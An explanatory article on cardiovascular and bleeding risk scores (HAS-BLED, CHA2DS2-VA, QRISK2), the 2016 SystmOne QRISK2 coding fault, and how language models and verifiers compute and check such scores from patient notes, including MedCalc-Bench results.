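"Her score is 2, so an anticoagulant is recommended" can't be checked without knowing which score and which guideline were used. The statement is correct for a CHA2DS2-VA score under the 2024 European guideline. For a CHA2DS2-VASc score under the 2023 US guideline, treatment is only "reasonable", which is weaker than "recommended". Under the 2021 NICE guideline, a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 does meet the cut-off for recommending an anticoagulant.

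A verifier should therefore require the full name of the score, the total, the guideline and its year. It should also ask which items earned points, because a missed diagnosis and a wrongly counted one can cancel out and leave the total correct. For the woman of 60 with treated hypertension, an adequate answer would be that her CHA2DS2-VA score is 1, for hypertension, and that an anticoagulant should be considered under the 2024 European guideline (class IIa). If an answer omits the guideline or the name of the score, the verifier should return it as incomplete, even if one possible reading would make it correct.

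## HAS-BLED: a score that does not decide treatment

HAS-BLED is the best-known score for the risk of bleeding on an anticoagulant. It runs from 0 to 9, and a total of 3 or more is conventionally considered a high risk of major bleeding. Both the US and the European guidelines advise against ruling out an anticoagulant because a patient scores 3 or more, even when the total is correct. An AI that has just compared a stroke score with its cut-off can easily make this mistake by treating 3 as a cut-off for treatment too.

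### The items and the study behind them

| Letter | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| H | Uncontrolled hypertension (systolic pressure above 160) | 1 |
| A | Abnormal kidney function (dialysis, a transplant, or creatinine of 200 µmol/L or more); abnormal liver function, such as cirrhosis | 1 each |
| S | Previous stroke | 1 |
| B | Previous bleeding, or a predisposition to it such as anaemia | 1 |
| L | Labile INR (in the target range less than 60% of the time) | 1 |
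| E | Age over 65 | 1 |
| D | Drugs that promote bleeding, such as aspirin or ibuprofen; eight or more units of alcohol a week | 1 each |

The INR (international normalised ratio) measures how slowly blood clots. Doctors use it to adjust the dose of warfarin and related drugs, usually aiming for a value between 2 and 3.

The score comes from *A novel user-friendly score (HAS-BLED)*, in which Pisters, Lane, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2010) analysed 3,978 people with atrial fibrillation in a European survey. They combined factors that predicted major bleeding in these patients with others known from earlier research. The C-statistic was 0.72, but there were only 53 major bleeds in a year, too few to give a reliable rate for each score. UC San Diego Health's guidance for clinicians, *Bleeding Risk Assessment*, lists a yearly risk of about 1% at a score of 0 or 1 and 12.5% at a score of 5. The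 12.5% could come from a single bleed among eight patients.

### What the guidelines recommend instead

In the US *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, Joglar and colleagues write that, for patients at high risk of stroke, bleeding scores "should not be used in isolation to determine eligibility for oral anticoagulation" (class 3, no benefit). In the European guideline, Van Gelder and colleagues also assign class III to using the scores "to decide on starting or withdrawing oral anticoagulation", because they fear that too many people would go untreated.

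An AI following the US guideline may mention HAS-BLED as one of several considerations, as long as the score doesn't determine the decision. The European guideline is stricter, and under it the score should play no part in deciding whether to start or stop anticoagulation.

Both guidelines give a class 1 recommendation to looking for correctable causes of bleeding. Van Gelder and colleagues advise controlling blood pressure, cutting alcohol to fewer than three standard drinks a week and offering alternatives to painkillers like ibuprofen. People with stable coronary disease who take an anticoagulant should not also take an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin beyond twelve months. Patients on warfarin whose INR is often out of range should switch to a DOAC if they can. The evidence for stomach-protecting drugs is weaker, as a large trial of pantoprazole found no significant effect on upper gut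 bleeding.

Some people should not take an anticoagulant because they have a specific diagnosis. Van Gelder and colleagues give two examples, a tumour that began inside the skull and a brain bleed caused by protein deposits in the brain's arteries. Joglar and colleagues add severe bleeding from a cause that can't be reversed. They consider long-term treatment still reasonable after a bleed caused by an isolated injury, a medical procedure or something treatable. HAS-BLED gives one point for a history of bleeding whatever the cause, so the total can't separate patients who should avoid the drug from those who can take it.

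### Why a high score is a poor reason to withhold treatment

A 78-year-old woman who has had a stroke and has a systolic pressure of 170 would score 3 on HAS-BLED, with one point each for age, stroke and hypertension, even if she had never bled and took nothing that promotes bleeding. The same three factors would give her 5 points on CHA2DS2-VA, and the European guideline recommends anticoagulation at a score of 2 or more. A rule that withheld anticoagulants at a HAS-BLED score of 3 would therefore deny her treatment because of the same factors that raise her risk of stroke.

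Joglar and colleagues make the same objection and add kidney disease to the shared factors. Conversely, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2018) found that the stroke score CHA2DS2-VASc also predicts major bleeding in people on anticoagulants.

In *Net clinical benefit of warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Friberg, Rosenqvist and Lip (2012) examined the records of 182,678 Swedish patients. For almost all of them, the risk of an ischaemic stroke without an anticoagulant was higher than the risk of a bleed inside the skull with one. The exceptions had a moderately raised risk of bleeding and a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 0, which alone would have ruled out treatment. For them, treatment meant a net loss of 1.7% a year. The study was not randomised, and doctors may have avoided giving warfarin to the patients they thought most likely to bleed, which would make treatment look safer than it is.

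HAS-BLED also predicts bleeding poorly. Its C-statistic was 0.72 in the original study but 0.63 when Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017) pooled seven later studies in *Comparing the ORBIT and HAS-BLED bleeding risk scores*. Joglar and colleagues cite 0.58 to 0.59 for the common bleeding scores in a French nationwide study. *Performance of multilabel machine learning models and risk stratification schemas* (Lu, Hutchens and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.522 for HAS-BLED, barely better than chance, among 9,670 patients who had been in hospital in Perth, Australia. Only 35% of those patients went home on an anticoagulant, so the study did not test the score in the people it is meant for. But a machine-learning model given more of the same hospital data reached 0.709, which suggests that the records held useful information that HAS-BLED does not use.

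The ORBIT score does little better, at 0.65 in the pooled studies. Britain's NICE tends to favour ORBIT, according to *HAS-BLED vs. ORBIT scores in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

A low total can also mislead. *Clinical phenotypes of older adults with non-valvular atrial fibrillation* describes a large group of untreated Japanese patients whose average HAS-BLED score was below 3. Their average age was 84, and 10.8% had already had a major bleed.

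### Weighing strokes against bleeds in one patient

An invented patient in Japan is a man of 84 who weighs 44 kg. He has had an ischaemic stroke, he bled from a stomach ulcer three years ago, and his systolic pressure is 166 despite treatment. His CHA2DS2-VA score is 5 (2 for age, 2 for stroke and 1 for hypertension). His HAS-BLED score is 4 (1 each for hypertension, stroke, bleeding and age).

The ELDERCARE-AF trial enrolled people much like him. The 984 patients randomly assigned to treatment groups were Japanese, aged 80 or over, and considered unsuitable for standard anticoagulant treatment by doctors. They received either a placebo or 15 mg a day of the DOAC edoxaban, a quarter of the usual dose. *Pharmacokinetics of Edoxaban 15 mg in Very Elderly Patients* gives the yearly rates.

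| Events per 100 people a year | Placebo | Edoxaban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere | 6.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 fewer |
| Major bleeding | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 more |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 fewer |

To combine the first two rows, someone has to say how bad a major bleed is compared with a stroke. Call that weight *w*, with a stroke counting as 1. The net benefit, in strokes per 100 people a year, is then

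4.4 − 1.5*w*.

Strokes often cause permanent disability, while many major bleeds outside the skull heal, so most people would probably set *w* below 1. Some researchers give more weight to bleeds in the brain. In a study of 13,559 Californian patients summarised by NEJM Clinician, one bleed inside the skull counted as 1.5 strokes and other bleeds did not count. By that measure, warfarin had a net benefit of 0.68% a year.

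The man's stroke risk is uncertain too. He also scores 5 on CHA2DS2-VASc, and published yearly stroke rates for that score range from 4.31% in the ATRIA figures that Joglar and colleagues reprint to 7.2% in *Anticoagulation for Stroke Prevention in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 review. If edoxaban prevents two thirds of strokes, as it did in the trial, it would prevent 2.8 strokes per 100 people a year at the lower rate.

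| Weight of a major bleed (*w*) | Net benefit at the trial's stroke rate | Net benefit at 4.31% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

Treatment is the better choice unless a bleed is at least about three times as bad as a stroke, or about twice as bad at the lower stroke rate. These figures are imprecise because *Laboratory Test Predictors for Major Bleeding in Elderly (≥80 Years) Patients* reports only 20 major bleeds on edoxaban and 11 on placebo. I calculate roughly that the drug's effect could range from making bleeding slightly less common to making it nearly four times as common. At the top of that range, it would cause about five extra bleeds per 100 people a year, and the man would benefit only if he considered a bleed somewhat less bad than a stroke.

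An AI might skip this weighing and compare his HAS-BLED percentage directly with his stroke percentage. That comparison is wrong even if both figures are accurate, because HAS-BLED estimates a patient's total risk of major bleeding, and the drug causes only part of that risk. In the trial, people on placebo had more than half as many bleeds as people on edoxaban.

Blood tests might change the decision. In the trial, nobody on edoxaban had a major bleed if they had none of three warning signs: low haemoglobin, slow clotting on a standard test, and a creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) below 30 mL/min. Patients with all three bled at a rate of 11.05% a year, but this figure is very uncertain because so few people bled. If this man's creatinine were 110 µmol/L, his clearance would be about 28 mL/min, given his age and weight. He would then have one of the warning signs but no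 kidney point on HAS-BLED.

Japanese doctors can offer him this treatment. *JCS/JHRS 2024 Guideline Focused Update on Management of Cardiac Arrhythmias* gives the 15 mg dose a class I recommendation for people aged 80 or over who are at high risk of bleeding and can't take approved doses. Low body weight is one of its criteria. *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity*, a 2026 review, warns against routine use elsewhere. In Europe, an anticoagulant would still be recommended for the man because of his stroke score, but doctors could not tell from these numbers how he would do on a larger dose.

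### The case for keeping the score

Potpara and colleagues think the 2024 European guideline was wrong to discourage the use of bleeding scores. They cite studies in which HAS-BLED predicted bleeding better than a simple count of correctable factors. Doctors can't change a patient's age or previous stroke, but these make correctable problems more dangerous, so a list that leaves them out will miss some of the people most likely to bleed. They also point out that none of the three references for the class III recommendation examined whether scores lead to undertreatment, and that one was an older US guideline.

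The second criticism is sound, and it weakens the European argument about undertreatment. But a score of 3 still doesn't justify withholding an anticoagulant, and Potpara and colleagues agree. They want doctors to use HAS-BLED to decide whom to see more often and what to correct. For the 84-year-old man, that would mean closer follow-up and better control of his blood pressure, which should also lower his risk of another stroke.

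Some evidence does favour withholding treatment at a high HAS-BLED score. *The safety and efficacy of vitamin K antagonist in atrial fibrillation patients* looked at warfarin-type drugs in people who had already had a bleeding ulcer. Among those with a high score on CHADS2, an older stroke score, the drugs had a net benefit equivalent to preventing 4.41 strokes per 100 patients a year if HAS-BLED was below 3, but a net harm equivalent to causing 2.76 if it was 3 or more.

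But INR control made an even larger difference. Patients in the target range at least 65% of the time had a net benefit of 5.14, while those in range less than 55% of the time had a net harm of 10.33. Because an unstable INR adds a point to HAS-BLED, poor control may explain part of the harm at high scores. Doctors can often address poor control by switching the patient to a DOAC. The result supports caution with warfarin after an ulcer, but only weakly supports a general cut-off.

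### Items that records often lack

The INR item applies only to people on warfarin-type drugs. Someone who has not started an anticoagulant has no INR history, and someone on a DOAC doesn't need INR monitoring, so both score 0 on this item. The score therefore has one fewer usable item when a doctor is deciding whether to start treatment.

Even for people on warfarin, INR data are often missing. Lu and colleagues left the INR item out because they could not establish it reliably. *Temporal trends in anticoagulation use and clinical outcomes among medicare beneficiaries* used a version with a maximum score of 8, because its insurance data lacked INR results, other laboratory values and patients' reports of drinking. *Effectiveness and Safety of Rivaroxaban Versus Warfarin among Nonvalvular Atrial Fibrillation Patients* also omitted the item, although its warfarin patients had an INR in range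 less than half the time on average. Many of them would have scored the point, so the published scores are probably too low.

Alcohol is harder still, because a note such as "drinks socially" doesn't show whether a patient drinks eight units a week, and the size of a unit varies. A British unit contains 8 g of alcohol and an American standard drink contains 14 g, so eight a week could mean 64 g or 112 g.

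The two scores also define similar items differently. A man whose blood pressure is 130 on treatment gets the hypertension point on CHA2DS2-VA but not on HAS-BLED. On his 65th birthday he gains an age point on CHA2DS2-VA but not yet on HAS-BLED. An AI that copies items from one score to the other can get either total wrong.

### Accepting the number and rejecting the step

Suppose an AI writes that the man of 84 has a HAS-BLED score of 4, which is high, so he should not take an anticoagulant. A verifier can confirm all four points and agree that 4 is in the usual high-risk range. The error is in the last step, because neither guideline recommends withholding treatment for a score in that range. The verifier should mark the score as correct and the reason for withholding treatment as invalid, then check whether the record contains a real contraindication. If his notes describe a brain bleed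 from protein deposits in the arteries, the advice may be right, but for a reason the AI did not give.

A program that checks only the total and the comparison with 3 would pass this answer. To catch the error, it also needs to store the action that guidelines recommend for each score, which for HAS-BLED is to look for causes of bleeding and correct them.

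## The QRISK2 software fault in English general practice

In 2016 English GPs learned that a calculator in their record system had been miscalculating some patients' cardiovascular risk, in some cases since 2009. It used QRISK2, the equation that NICE then recommended for deciding whom to offer a statin. The equation was sound, but the software had mistranslated codes in patients' records and so entered wrong values into it.

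### From the first warnings to the repair

GPs using SystmOne, a record system supplied by TPP, could open the QRISK2 calculator inside a patient's record and find the form already filled in. Pop-up messages had warned for some months that the results might be inaccurate, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, but the calculator stayed available. TPP identified the cause in April 2016, and GPs began to receive lists of patients whose scores might be wrong. Pulse reported that the first lists named around 20 patients for each GP partner and went back only to October 2015.

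In May the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, directed TPP to switch the calculator off. A spokesperson said in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016) that GPs could instead use the public QRISK2 website, which did not have the fault. TPP then built new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the NHS's data agency, and had the tool externally validated. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) confirmed the repair. It said that some scores had been too high and others too low, but that the overall risk to patients was low.

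TPP put the number of patients affected at 260,000 to 270,000, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). That is about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. NHS England also told GPs, in a letter reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, that an average practice might need to review about 100 patients. The total therefore looks like an estimate of patients to review, and the number of wrong scores since 2009 could be larger.

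### How the right equation gave wrong scores

GPs record most diagnoses as codes, and one disease can have many of them. A calculator that fills in its inputs automatically needs a map linking each relevant code to an input, such as diabetes or atrial fibrillation. QRISK2 used one version of the codes, Read 2, and SystmOne used another, CTV3, so the map also had to convert between them. TPP said that some codes were already missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that the conversion added more errors.

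Suppose a GP has recorded rheumatoid arthritis, which raises a QRISK2 score, under a code that the map lacks. The calculator finds no arthritis and enters "no", as it would for someone without the disease. The score is too low but looks normal. If the map links a code to a disease the patient doesn't have, the score is too high.

One wrong input can change a risk score substantially. The 60-year-old man in the PREVENT example has a ten-year risk of 5.1%. If he also had diabetes, it would be 9.1%, so software that missed the diagnosis would understate his risk by more than two fifths.

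According to NHS England's letter, the code errors did not affect the score if a clinician cleared the form and typed in the patient's details. The software could therefore give the same patient two different scores, depending on whether the clinician did this. The fault also affected the searches that practices ran to find people at high risk, so doctors may never have identified some patients who needed treatment.

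### Checking the inputs against the record

An AI system may take its inputs from the same prefilled fields. If the verifier reads those fields too, it will get the same wrong percentage, and their agreement will seem to confirm the result. This happens even if the verifier uses a different program. A GP who copied the values from the SystmOne form into the unaffected website would have reproduced the error.

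To catch the error, the verifier has to check the source entries: the original codes and their dates, laboratory reports, prescriptions and hospital letters. "No" answers need as much attention as "yes" answers. If the form lists no arthritis for a woman who takes methotrexate and sees a rheumatologist, someone should look further.

Typing the values in by hand can also introduce errors. QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, needs 22 pieces of information, according to Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*. If a GP got one item in a hundred wrong, about one form in five would contain a mistake. Typing mistakes vary from patient to patient, while a mapping error tends to recur in everyone with the same code, so comparing prefilled and hand-entered scores for a batch of patients can show which kind of error is present.

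If a mapping error affects one record in 50, a random sample of 150 records has a 95% chance of including at least one affected record. A random sample is too small for rare codes, so it would be better to create a test patient for every code on the list.

### Small changes near a cut-off

NICE had lowered its statin cut-off from 20% to 10% in 2014. Tests suggested that the average gap between the original and the new scores was relatively small, but a small change is enough for someone near a cut-off. A patient who moves from 9.7% to 10.2% becomes eligible for a statin, while one who moves from 13% to 18% gets the same advice as before. NHS England's clinical directors therefore asked practices to review patients in this order:

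| Priority | Patients | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not on a statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or a condition that calls for a statin without a score |
| 2 | Not on a statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | On a statin | 10% or more | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no drug for it | Below 20% | 20% or more |

(The last row reflects the blood pressure guidance of the time, which recommended drugs for mildly raised pressure if ten-year risk was above 20%.)

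Patients who might have missed a statin had priority because they faced the greatest potential harm. Grant Ingrams, a GP on the profession's IT committee, pointed out that the fault could also have harmed patients by exposing them to side effects from a statin they never needed.

These groups reflect changes in the patients as well as the fault, because TPP calculated the new scores from current data. A woman who scored 8% in 2010 and 12% in 2016 would be in the second group, but she was also six years older. Isolating the fault's effect would require running the corrected calculator on her 2010 data. The current score was still the right one for deciding what to do next, and NHS England told GPs to use it.

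TPP said GPs would need to see only a "handful" of patients, those the error had pushed across a cut-off. Ingrams told Pulse that the number needing a consultation could be quite high.

### Patients already taking a statin

Better software could not solve the problem with the third group, because QRISK uses the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL cholesterol, and statins lower that ratio. For example, a woman with a total cholesterol of 6.0 mmol/L, an HDL of 1.2 and an LDL of 4.0 before treatment has a ratio of 5.0. If a statin cuts her LDL by 40%, her total falls to 4.4 and her ratio to 3.7, which lowers her score.

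Suppose her original score was 11% and her new one is 8%. She may never have needed the statin, or the new score may be low because the statin is working. The practice can't tell which from the original score, because it came from the faulty calculator. The same difference between treated and untreated risk complicates the calibration of PREVENT. If her record still held the readings from before treatment, the practice could calculate what her score should have been then, but not what it would be today without the drug.

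NHS England advised GPs to tell such patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. They could stay on the statin or try stopping it. Those who stopped could have their risk checked every year and restart if it rose above 10%. A verifier should report the untreated score as unknown, and should not mark the prescription as an error just because the current score is 8%.

### The present NICE rule

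NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), the current guideline, recommends that doctors use QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, including those with type 2 diabetes. If the score is 10% or more and lifestyle changes have not worked or are not suitable, it recommends offering atorvastatin 20 mg.

Under the NICE guideline, doctors should not rule out a statin just because a patient's score is below 10%, if the patient has an informed preference for it or there is concern that the score underestimates their risk. An AI can therefore suggest a statin at 8% and stay within the guideline, provided that it gives one of these reasons. When NICE proposed this change, Pulse reported its estimate that about 50 of every 1,000 people with a 5% risk would develop heart disease or have a stroke over ten years without treatment, and that about 20 of them would avoid this if all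 1,000 took a statin.

NICE warns that risk tools may underestimate risk in several groups, including people treated for HIV, people who have recently stopped smoking and people already taking drugs for cardiovascular risk factors. Others should not have a score at all, because their risk is already high:

- **Type 1 diabetes.** NICE says to offer a statin to adults who are over 40, have had diabetes for more than ten years, or have kidney damage or other risk factors. For younger adults, doctors should consider one.
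- **Kidney disease** (an eGFR below 60, or albumin in the urine). NICE says to offer atorvastatin 20 mg to people with chronic kidney disease.
- **Inherited lipid disorders**, such as familial hypercholesterolaemia, which has its own guideline.

People aged 85 or over are outside the age range, and doctors should consider a statin for them on the basis of age.

The form on the QRISK website has a box for stage 3 to 5 kidney disease, although NICE says not to score people with an eGFR below 60. A missing kidney code can therefore lower a patient's score and hide that the patient qualifies for a statin without needing a score.

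The version of QRISK also affects the score. NICE accepts QRISK2 until suppliers update their systems, but asks for QRISK3 in people with conditions that QRISK2 leaves out, such as migraine, lupus and severe mental illness. In 2023/24 GPs still used QRISK2 for about 8 million scores, 92% of the total. Its developers also recalibrated QRISK2 every year, according to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, so two correct QRISK2 calculators from different years can give the same patient different scores.

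The website now tells health professionals not to use it for direct patient care, so it is no longer a simple fallback. NICE's *Update information* (2023) records that the guideline dropped its reference to the online version in October 2025 for that reason. In September 2025, GPs were still complaining that their main record systems had no built-in QRISK3.

### Later faults

In February 2021 the NHS used a risk tool called QCovid to add 1.7 million people in England to the Covid-19 shielding list. The tool wrongly treated some women who had once had gestational diabetes, a form that arises in pregnancy, as if they still had diabetes. NHS Digital, which ran the tool, blamed coded data drawn from several systems, according to Digital Health's *NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield* (2021).

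Missing data caused a different problem in QCovid. Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* reports that the tool treated people with no recorded weight as obese, with a body mass index of 31, and people with no recorded ethnicity as Black. About 430,000 people had at least one of these defaults. Officials had chosen high-risk values to avoid missing anyone at risk, and a note in the record showed GPs whether the tool had used them. Some people received scores that were too high, but this approach is safer than entering "no" for missing data without alerting the user.

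Checking the source entry does not help if the entry is wrong. Pulse's *GPs asked to review Down’s patients amid new shielding coding error* reports another error from the shielding programme, in which women carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome had a code in their own records saying that they had the condition. Even a perfect map between codes would have passed this mistake on. A verifier would need to read the antenatal notes or ask the patient to find it.

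The move to a newer coding system, SNOMED CT, raised doubts about QRISK2 again. In November 2022 EMIS, another supplier of GP records, announced that it would remove the calculator, partly because it doubted that the tool was valid with the new codes. Pulse's *EMIS to continue offering QRisk until next year* (2023) reports that NHS England and QRISK2's developers compared the two sets of codes and found "discrepancies", but judged the clinical risk low and smaller than the benefit of keeping the calculator. EMIS kept it. This was probably the right decision, since without a built-in calculator GPs would have typed in more values by hand or scored fewer people. But as in 2016, GPs could not tell from a low average risk which patients near the 10% cut-off had the wrong score.

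### How the UK regulates calculators

*Appendix 2*, the MHRA's guidance on clinical calculators, classifies software mainly by whether the user can easily verify the result. Software that adds up a few points is unlikely to be a medical device. Complex cardiovascular risk scores are likely to be devices, as are calculators that pull data from a patient's record if the user can't easily check the calculation or the data. By that reasoning, a simple CHA2DS2-VASc form may not be regulated as a device when a doctor fills it in, but may be when software fills it in from the record.

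One GP who commented on the EMIS dispute objected that regulators shouldn't treat a risk calculator like a laboratory machine, because a risk score is "closer to a weather forecast than a thermometer". That is a fair description of the prediction, which can be reasonable even if the patient never has a heart attack, but testers can still check whether the software read a diabetes code correctly. The stronger objection is that regulation can lead suppliers to remove useful tools from GP systems. EMIS gave changing device rules as its other reason for planning to remove QRISK2.

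Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to report serious incidents and clearer duties to consider corrective action and warn users, according to *Implementation of the future regulations*. These duties are directly relevant to the months when SystmOne displayed warnings but kept the calculator running.

The rules manufacturers must meet before selling a device are also changing. In *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), Latham & Watkins expected the new regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027. Under the draft, most medical software would stay in class I, the lowest-risk class, while current EU rules generally put it in class IIa. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that regulatory specialists have raised concerns about how the draft classifies software.

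The QRISK3 engine that suppliers can build into their systems is already registered as a class I medical device, but that doesn't establish that a supplier's software feeds it the right values. Manufacturers of class I devices generally certify their own compliance, so a practice buying such a system should ask whether anyone has compared its scores from prefilled values with scores from values entered by hand from the same records.

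## Language models computing scores from patient notes

The faulty QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne read only coded entries. Language models can also read free text, such as clinic letters and discharge summaries, which is the only place many inputs appear. To compute a score from a note, a model has to know the scoring rule, find the inputs and do the arithmetic, and it can make mistakes at each step. Most research on how often models make these mistakes uses the same benchmark.

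### MedCalc-Bench

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses 55 calculators from MDCalc's list of popular ones. Thirty-six are equations, such as the formula for LDL cholesterol, and 19 are points scores, such as the HEART score for people with chest pain. The benchmark has 1,047 test questions, with at most 20 for each calculator. Each question gives a patient note and names the value to calculate. It comes with a worked explanation and a reference label, which is the answer counted as correct.

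The notes came from published case reports, exam questions and invented cases. GPT-4 extracted the inputs, medical professionals corrected them, and a template then calculated the reference answer. The researchers found no suitable notes for 21 calculators, so they filled in templates or had clinicians write notes. The notes average about 530 words, but those for drug doses average only 31. A hospital record can run to hundreds of pages and hold several values for the same test, so a model that does well on the benchmark may still fail to find the right input in practice.

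Points scores and dates must match the reference label exactly, but for other equations the benchmark accepts any answer within 5% of the label. For the man of 60 whose PREVENT risk is 5.1%, it would accept any answer from 4.8% to 5.4%. An answer of 4.9% would pass, even though it would put him below the 5% cut-off and weaken the statin recommendation from class 1 to class 2a.

Because each question names the score, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose the right one. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by cutting off published case reports just before the first mention of a score and asking which one to use. On 100 multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, chose correctly 66% of the time, while two medical trainees were correct on 90% and 69%. In one explanation that the researchers count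 as an error, the model's objection was that the ASCVD risk calculator is only for people without a history of ASCVD. That looks right, since it is true of both the PCE and PREVENT. Wan and colleagues suggest that having several versions of the calculator may have caused the confusion.

### From half right to about nine in ten

GPT-4, the best model in the original tests, answered 50.9% of the questions correctly when the prompt included a worked example and 37.9% without one. Models now do far better. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.24% in February 2026 when it could write and run Python code. Their own system, published in October, scored 86.73%, but they acknowledge that the difference may be due to chance. These two scores are from a corrected,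 1,100-question version of the benchmark, since some of the original reference answers were wrong.

*LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures for a system that Claude Opus 5 both built and runs. On 1,100 notes, the system scored 94.45% when another model judged whether each answer matched the reference label, and 87.55% when the text had to match exactly. Many of the 76 answers that make up the difference may be correct values in a different format, but a lenient judge could also have accepted answers that were close but wrong. Both figures may also overstate how well the system works, because the paper reports only systems that beat a preset target, and Wu and colleagues can't rule out that public material used to build the system overlapped with the test questions.

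### Checking every step

A correct final answer can still come from a wrong formula or a misread value. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, therefore checked four things in each answer: the formula (F), the values extracted from the note (E), the calculation (C) and the final answer (A). They wrote the overall result as

κ = V(F) ∧ V(E) ∧ V(C) ∧ V(A),

where V is true if a step passes and ∧ means "and". An answer counts as correct only if all four steps pass. They also replaced the 5% tolerance with a stricter one, so a result with two decimal places has to be within 0.005 of the reference label.

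Under these rules, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. About three in ten answers that had previously passed now failed. Part of the fall probably comes from the stricter tolerance rather than from wrong reasoning.

One of the answers shows how a 5% tolerance can hide a wrong formula. A man with very high blood sugar had a measured sodium of 127 mmol/L, and the question asked for his sodium corrected for glucose. The right formula gives 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2. The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, with the wrong coefficient and without subtracting 100. This was within 5% of the reference label, so it passed. The correction should have added 10.2, but anything from 3.4 to 17.1 would have passed.

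Checking each step also helps to locate errors. For each step, Wang and colleagues calculate how often it is right when all earlier steps are right, and the share of wrong answers in which it is the first step to fail. If extraction is usually the first to fail, a better calculator won't help much.

A language model did this marking, so the marks can be wrong too. On 46 answers that medical experts also marked, the model agreed with them on 97.8% of final answers and 90.2% of formulas, but only 78.3% of extracted values. The experts agreed with each other on only 84.8% of extracted values. A verifier that relies on a model to check the inputs should expect some false alarms and some missed errors.

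### A right total from four wrong steps

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, a proposal for auditing AI reasoning, give an example that uses CHA2DS2-VASc. A man of 58 has atrial fibrillation, treated hypertension and type 2 diabetes. He weighs 85 kg and his creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL. His score is 2, with one point each for hypertension and diabetes. In the example, a model reaches this total by four flawed steps:

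1. To decide whether he is 75 or over, it compares 75 with his weight and then with his creatinine. Since 1.4 is less than 75, it gives no points.
2. It skips the item for ages 65 to 74.
3. It gives a point for hypertension because raised creatinine suggests kidney disease, which often accompanies high blood pressure. The note states that he has hypertension, but the model doesn't use that statement.
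4. It considers vascular disease and sex together instead of separately.

The last step is untidy but harmless, because the man gets no points for either item. The other steps happen to do no harm in his case. Anyone who works through the note will get a score of 2, and the US guideline recommends an anticoagulant for a man with that score. A verifier who is checking only this recommendation can accept it after recomputing the score from the note.

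The wrong steps matter if the same system will score other patients. The table applies them to four other men with atrial fibrillation.

| Man | Correct score | Score by the flawed steps | Effect on the US advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76, hypertension and diabetes, creatinine 1.4 | 4 | 2 | None |
| 58, hypertension and diabetes, creatinine 0.9 | 2 | 1 | "Reasonable" instead of "recommended" |
| 58, diabetes only, creatinine 1.4 | 1 | 2 | "Recommended" instead of "reasonable" |
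| 68, no other condition, creatinine 0.9 | 1 | 0 | No anticoagulant instead of "reasonable" |

They also matter if the verifier reads the model's explanation instead of the note, or if someone copies the explanation into the record, where a later doctor could mistake the guess about kidney disease for a diagnosis.

Huang and colleagues' case is only an illustration. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) measured how flawed steps relate to wrong answers in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*. They trained a small model to set out its working in a code-like format, so that simple programs could check, for example, whether it had evaluated every item in a points score. In 14.0% of answers, the number of items evaluated didn't match the number in the rule. Of these answers, 21% were correct, compared with 47% of the answers that passed the check.

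For equations, by contrast, answers with an arithmetic error were correct about as often as the rest (84% and 83%). Nearly half the answers (49.0%) contained such an error, but most of the errors were probably small, because the programs tested for exact equality while the benchmark allows a margin. A verifier should treat a skipped item as a serious warning but can usually ignore a discrepancy in the third decimal place.

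A language model can choose the wrong calculator and still give the right answer. In *AgentMD* (2024), Jin, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a library of 2,164 calculators and a set of multiple-choice questions about patients' risk. GPT-4 chose the wrong calculator for 62 questions but answered 26 of them correctly.

### Letting code do the arithmetic

Many systems now use a language model to find the inputs in the note and ordinary code to calculate the score, so the same inputs always give the same score. In Wu and colleagues' system, the model looks up a description of the calculator, extracts each input with the passage that supports it, and passes the inputs to one of 55 coded calculators. The code returns the result and the inputs it used, and flags implausible values or units so that the model can recheck them. A verifier can then check each input against its passage without following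 the model's reasoning.

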